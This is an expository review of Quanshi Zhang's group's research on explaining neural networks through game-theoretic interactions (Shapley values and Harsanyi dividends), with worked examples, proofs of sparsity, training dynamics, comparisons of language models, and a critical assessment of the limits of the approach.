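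Zhang objected mainly that semantic explanations conflict. Several popular methods for highlighting the important pixels in a picture gave different results, and some seemed to do little more than detect edges. He called many of them "heuristic technologies, rather than science". In his view, they had little theory behind them, no convincing way to be evaluated and little use in improving a network. The mathematical work mostly covered very shallow or infinitely wide networks, and Zhang added that a proof is not the same as understanding.

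He wanted a science with proven foundations, strictly defined concepts, and measures of a network's abilities that agree with one another and help people build better networks. On his last slide, he conceded that the field was still far from this.

In July 2021, Zhang co-organised a workshop at the ICML conference. Its page, ICML's *Theoretic Foundation, Criticism, and Application Trend of Explainable AI* (2021), lists six bottlenecks:

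- The field has no theoretical definition of explainable AI, or even a widely used formulation of any one explanation task.
- Nobody has a good formulation of what the "semantics" in a network are.
- Researchers have barely explored how to connect neural networks with symbolic AI, which works with explicit concepts and rules.
- Nobody knows how to check that an explanation is correct.
- Scores for the importance of inputs don't connect to a network's wider abilities, such as how well it handles new data.
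- Explanations rarely lead to better designs or much better performance.

### Crediting words for what they do together

Zhang's group has tried to meet most of these demands with one tool from game theory. It starts from the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a fair way to divide a joint result among the players of a game. For a network, the players are input variables, such as words or patches of an image, and the result is an output score. Let v(S) be the output when only the inputs in the set S are visible, with a neutral "baseline value" in place of each of the others. The Shapley value of input i, out of n inputs, is

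φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. In words, reveal the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and average the change in the output when i appears.

A network that scores the sentiment of "not good" might output 0 with neither word present, −0.2 with only "not", 1.0 with only "good" and −0.9 with both. If "not" is added first, it changes the score by −0.2, and "good" then changes it by −0.7. If "good" is added first, it changes the score by 1.0, and "not" then changes it by −1.9. Averaging the two orders gives Shapley values of −1.05 for "not" and 0.15 for "good". These add up to the right total, but they make "good" look mildly positive in a negative phrase and hide the interaction between the two words.

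An interaction is the part of the output that appears only when all the inputs in a set are present:

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T)

where the sum runs over every subset T of S. Game theorists call this the Harsanyi dividend. For "not good", the joint interaction is −0.9 − (−0.2) − 1.0 + 0 = −1.7. The two single-word terms are −0.2 and 1.0, and all the terms add up to −0.9, the output for the full phrase. The Shapley value simply shares each interaction equally among its members, which is how half of the −1.7 ended up with "good".

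### An identity and a discovery

Ren, Li and colleagues (2021) proved in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* that the interactions sum to the network's output however the input is masked. With ten inputs, the sums match the outputs for all 1,024 (2¹⁰) masked versions. The group calls this faithfulness. However, the proof works for any function, including one that returns random numbers, because it only rewrites 1,024 outputs as 1,024 interactions.

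This makes one of their comparisons less impressive than it looks. On a census dataset, the interactions matched a network's masked outputs with practically zero error, while the error for Shapley values was 55.6. The interactions are guaranteed to match these outputs, which a method that gives each input only one number can hardly do.

Their better test used functions with known answers. In y = x₁x₃ + x₃x₄x₅ + x₄x₆, for example, the true patterns are the three products. Such functions suit their method, which measures products of this kind. It found exactly the right patterns, for an overlap score of 1.00, against 0.61 for the best rival. On two networks they had trained to imitate known logical functions, it scored 0.97 and 0.98, against 0.87 and 0.90.

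The empirical claim is that only a few interactions matter in a trained network, and that these few are meaningful. In *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, Li and Zhang (2023) wrote that I(S) might instead be "just a mathematical transformation", and they ran four kinds of test on networks trained on tables, images and 3D shapes.

They began with sparsity, counting an interaction as salient if its strength was more than 5% of the strongest interaction's. Each input had only about 20 to 80 salient interactions. To test whether interactions transferred between inputs, they raised the threshold to 10% and collected the most frequent salient interactions in a category. A list of 30 to 100 usually covered more than 60% to 80% of the salient interactions in each example.

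To test transfer between networks, they measured the share of one network's salient interactions that were also salient in another network trained for the same task. The share ranged from 0.5 to 0.95 and was highest for the strongest interactions. For randomly chosen sets it was usually below 0.05, but this is a weak baseline because most random sets are of medium size, and two networks that both favour small sets would easily exceed it. A given interaction also pushed examples of a category in the same direction more than 80% of the time, where the minimum possible is 50%.

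The most persuasive evidence comes from cases where the pattern broke down. When Li and Zhang gave some training examples random labels, or added noise to the inputs, the interactions transferred less well and their effects were less consistent in direction, although the sums still matched the outputs, as they must. Transfer therefore reflects something about what a network has learned and doesn't follow from the algebra. In another experiment, all the birds were blue and all the backgrounds red, so the networks could succeed on colour alone, and interactions between several patches became weak.

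### Proving that few interactions matter

Li and Zhang had no proof that sparsity should occur. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, which appeared at a conference in 2024, supplied one under three assumptions:

- No interaction involves more than M inputs.
- On average, the output rises as more inputs become visible.
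- It does not collapse when some are hidden. If m inputs give an average output of u, then a smaller number m′ must give at least (m′/m)ᵖ · u, for some positive constant p.

Under these conditions, the number of salient interactions grows roughly as a power of n instead of doubling with each extra input. In a later paper, the group put the power at about 1.9 to 2.2 in practice. Going from 10 to 20 inputs would raise the limit about fourfold, while the number of possible sets rises from 1,024 to more than a million. The limit becomes much looser if positive and negative interactions nearly cancel.

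Ren, Gao and colleagues checked this on three language models, using ten words from each of 1,000 sentences:

| Model | Sentences where the average output always rises | Actual salient interactions | Proved upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 89.87% | 28.73 | 197.84 |
| LLaMA-7B | 84.52% | 50.53 | 293.20 |
| Aquila-7B | 87.46% | 30.13 | 184.23 |

The counts are averages, out of 1,024 possible interactions. A limit of 293 is more than a quarter of these, so at this size the proof explains only part of the sparsity. The sentences that didn't meet the second assumption also had fairly few salient interactions, about 43 to 80 on average, but the proof doesn't cover them.

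The paper describes cases where sparsity fails. When the task is deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, every digit matters and there may be no small set of important combinations. Random noise in the output also prevents sparsity, because an interaction among k inputs is a sum of 2ᵏ noisy numbers.

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues replaced the three assumptions with two: the average output rises as more inputs become visible, and it rises smoothly. They tested image networks, language models with up to 14 billion parameters and a network for 3D shapes. The average number of salient interactions ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 and did not depend much on model size. The 100 strongest interactions accounted for 99.7% of the variation in the outputs.

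These later counts come from a more flexible method that adds "OR" interactions, which take effect when at least one input in the set is visible. For example, either of two spotted patches may be enough to suggest a Dalmatian. With ten inputs, there are about 2,048 interactions to describe 1,024 outputs, so many descriptions fit. The program picks the one with the smallest total strength, which favours sparse answers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that it did not guarantee sparse results. Running the same procedure on scrambled outputs would show how much of the sparsity the procedure itself creates.

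### How interactions change during training

If interactions are the basic units of what a network has learned, they should explain how it learns. In *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024), Ren, Zhang and colleagues studied how the strength of interactions of different orders changes during training. An interaction's order is the number of inputs in its set. Before training, medium-order interactions have most of the strength. In the first phase of training, these random interactions fade and the network learns low-order ones. In the second, it gradually learns higher-order ones, and at about the same time the gap between its errors on training data and on new data starts to widen. This gap is the usual sign of overfitting, in which a network learns quirks of its training examples.

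Their proof treats training as a regression with noise that slowly fades. The variance of the noise on an interaction doubles with each extra input. While the noise is large, the best solution relies on simple interactions. As the noise shrinks, more complicated ones become worth learning.

The theoretical curves matched the real ones well across several kinds of network. To produce them, Ren, Zhang and colleagues took the final interactions from the finished network and chose the noise level at each stage that gave the best match. The match still supports their account, because one adjustable number per stage leaves little freedom to fit a whole curve. But the account doesn't predict what a network will learn from its data and design.

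In the 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues checked the link with overfitting by training two copies of an image network on separate halves of a dataset and looking for interactions common to both. The two networks shared more than 70% of the strength of single-input effects, but only 32.75% of the strength of interactions among six inputs.

*Towards the first principles of explaining DNNs* (Zhou, Ren and Zhang, 2025) discusses whether interactions could be a first-principles explanation of a network, and presents the learning dynamics as a case for it. If that means deriving a network's behaviour from more basic facts, it is a very strong claim, because the two-phase theory has to start from the finished network's interactions. By 2026, Zhang and colleagues were more cautious, writing that interactions are "not the only possible representation" of what a network does and are not fully equivalent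 to the function it computes.

### Language models

The group's first paper to look for sparse interactions in a large language model was *Can the Inference Logic of Large Language Models be Disentangled into Symbolic Concepts?* (2023). Its recent work compares models. In *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026), Lou, Yan and colleagues gave two models the same prompt and examined the interactions behind each model's score for the same next word. They counted an interaction as shared if it appeared in both models and either raised the score in both or lowered it in both.

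How much the models agree depends on whether one counts their shared interactions or measures the net effect. For each prediction, the models shared only 2 to 22 interactions, while 58 to 78 were unshared. But the unshared ones largely cancelled each other out. By net effect, shared interactions accounted for 61% to 77% of the score in pairs of more advanced models, such as Qwen3-8B and LLaMA3-8B, and for less in pairs with older ones. The researchers also chose a next word that both models ranked highly, which makes agreement more likely.

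Lou and colleagues describe each interaction as a phrase that the model has learned to use. Some are easy to understand that way, such as "strong" and "spatial" together raising the score for "variation". Others aren't, such as "virtually" and "virginia" together raising the score for the word fragment "min". Defining an interaction exactly doesn't guarantee that a person can make sense of it.

Other papers from 2026 use the same tool to study practical questions about language models. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* deals with how the wording of a prompt affects a model, and *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* with how removing some of a model's weights changes it. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* applies the tool to fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples. It also contains a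 warning that a little noise in the output can greatly change the interactions, especially high-order ones, and describes a step for removing that noise first.

The amount of computation required is a serious obstacle to going further. Computing every interaction among ten words takes 1,024 runs of the model, and among 30 words it would take more than a billion. Lou and colleagues therefore used ten words from each prompt, had the model predict a single word, and left out larger models and closed frontier ones. They cite two methods that researchers outside the group developed to address this problem. SPEX (2025) extends interaction explanations to larger inputs, and ProxySPEX uses sparsity to reduce the number of runs. Such methods are useful only if relatively few interactions matter, so they give the general idea some independent support, though they don't test the group's proofs.

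### Two choices left to the researcher

In the 2020 tutorial, Zhang listed two unsolved problems with Shapley values: how to choose the baseline values and how to divide the input into players. Both problems also apply to interactions.

The baseline matters because the score for "good" alone in "not good" depends on what the program puts in place of "not". If one filler gives 1.0 and another gives 0.4, the joint interaction changes from −1.7 to −1.1, although the network and the sentence are the same. The sums match the outputs in both cases, so this check can't establish which filler is right.

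Ren, Li and colleagues admitted that sparsity depends partly on this choice, and proposed letting the program learn the baseline values that give the sparsest explanation. They kept each value within a tenth of a standard deviation of the input's average so that it would still represent missing information. This is a sensible way to get shorter explanations, but it would be circular to choose baselines for their sparsity and then present the sparsity as a discovery. The group has other evidence, since Li and Zhang found sparse interactions with simpler baselines, such as the average for tables and zero for images of digits. Those baselines are conventions, though, and nobody has shown that a network treats an average pixel as no information.

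How the input is divided can change the answer just as much. If the program treats "not good" as one input, there is a single effect of −0.9 and no interaction. The division can also shift credit between words. If the three words "take it easy" have a joint interaction of 3 and no other effects, each word gets a Shapley value of 1, so "take" and "it" get 2 between them. If the program treats "take it" as one input, the 3 is split between two inputs instead of three, and "take it" gets only 1.5.

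dblp lists a 2025 conference paper by Xinhao Zheng, Huiqi Deng and Zhang on attributions for such groups of inputs. In practice, people still divide the inputs into groups. For the 2026 tests, Zhang and colleagues picked meaningful phrases by hand from each prompt. They divided each image into a grid, chose the ten blocks with the strongest average activation, and left the rest visible throughout. The sparse description therefore covers how those ten blocks combine against a fixed background.

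### What the outputs leave out

The first problem raised in the tutorial was that explanations conflict. The group's answer, according to Ren, Gao and colleagues, is that fourteen attribution methods all divide up the same interaction effects, but in different ways. For example, one method might split the −1.7 evenly between "not" and "good", while another might give more of it to "not". This helps explain why the methods disagree, but it doesn't show which one to use.

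There is less evidence that interactions help to improve networks. In the tutorial, Zhang reported that limiting interactions could make a network handle new data better. He also reported a practical result that strengthens adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image that fool a network. He found that limiting interactions in these attacks made those designed on one network work better on others, raising success rates from 54.6–98.8% to 70.2–99.1%.

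A broader criticism applies to any attempt to explain a network after training. Ren, Zhang and colleagues cite Cynthia Rudin, an invited speaker at the 2021 workshop, who argued that inaccurate explanations could do harm where the stakes are high. They also cite Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues, who called it a false hope to rely on current explanation methods for medical decisions. The group replies that its explanations are sparse, match the network's output on every masked input, and transfer between examples. But in the same paper, they object to simple stand-in models because matching a network's outputs doesn't guarantee the same reasoning, and this objection also applies to their own list of interactions.

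I(S) is defined using only a network's outputs, so two networks that give the same outputs on every masked input have the same interactions, however differently they work inside. Mechanistic interpretability research examines the inside directly, looking for neurons or circuits that carry out a particular step. Zhang and colleagues present the difference as an advantage, since interactions belong to the whole network and transfer between models in a way that they say individual neurons do not. This is a fair point for comparing models with different designs.

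In his 2019 talk, Zhang had imagined a person finding and fixing the filter that misidentified a river as a road. Interactions would be less useful for this kind of repair, because they could show which patches of the picture caused the car's error when they appeared together, but not which filter was responsible.
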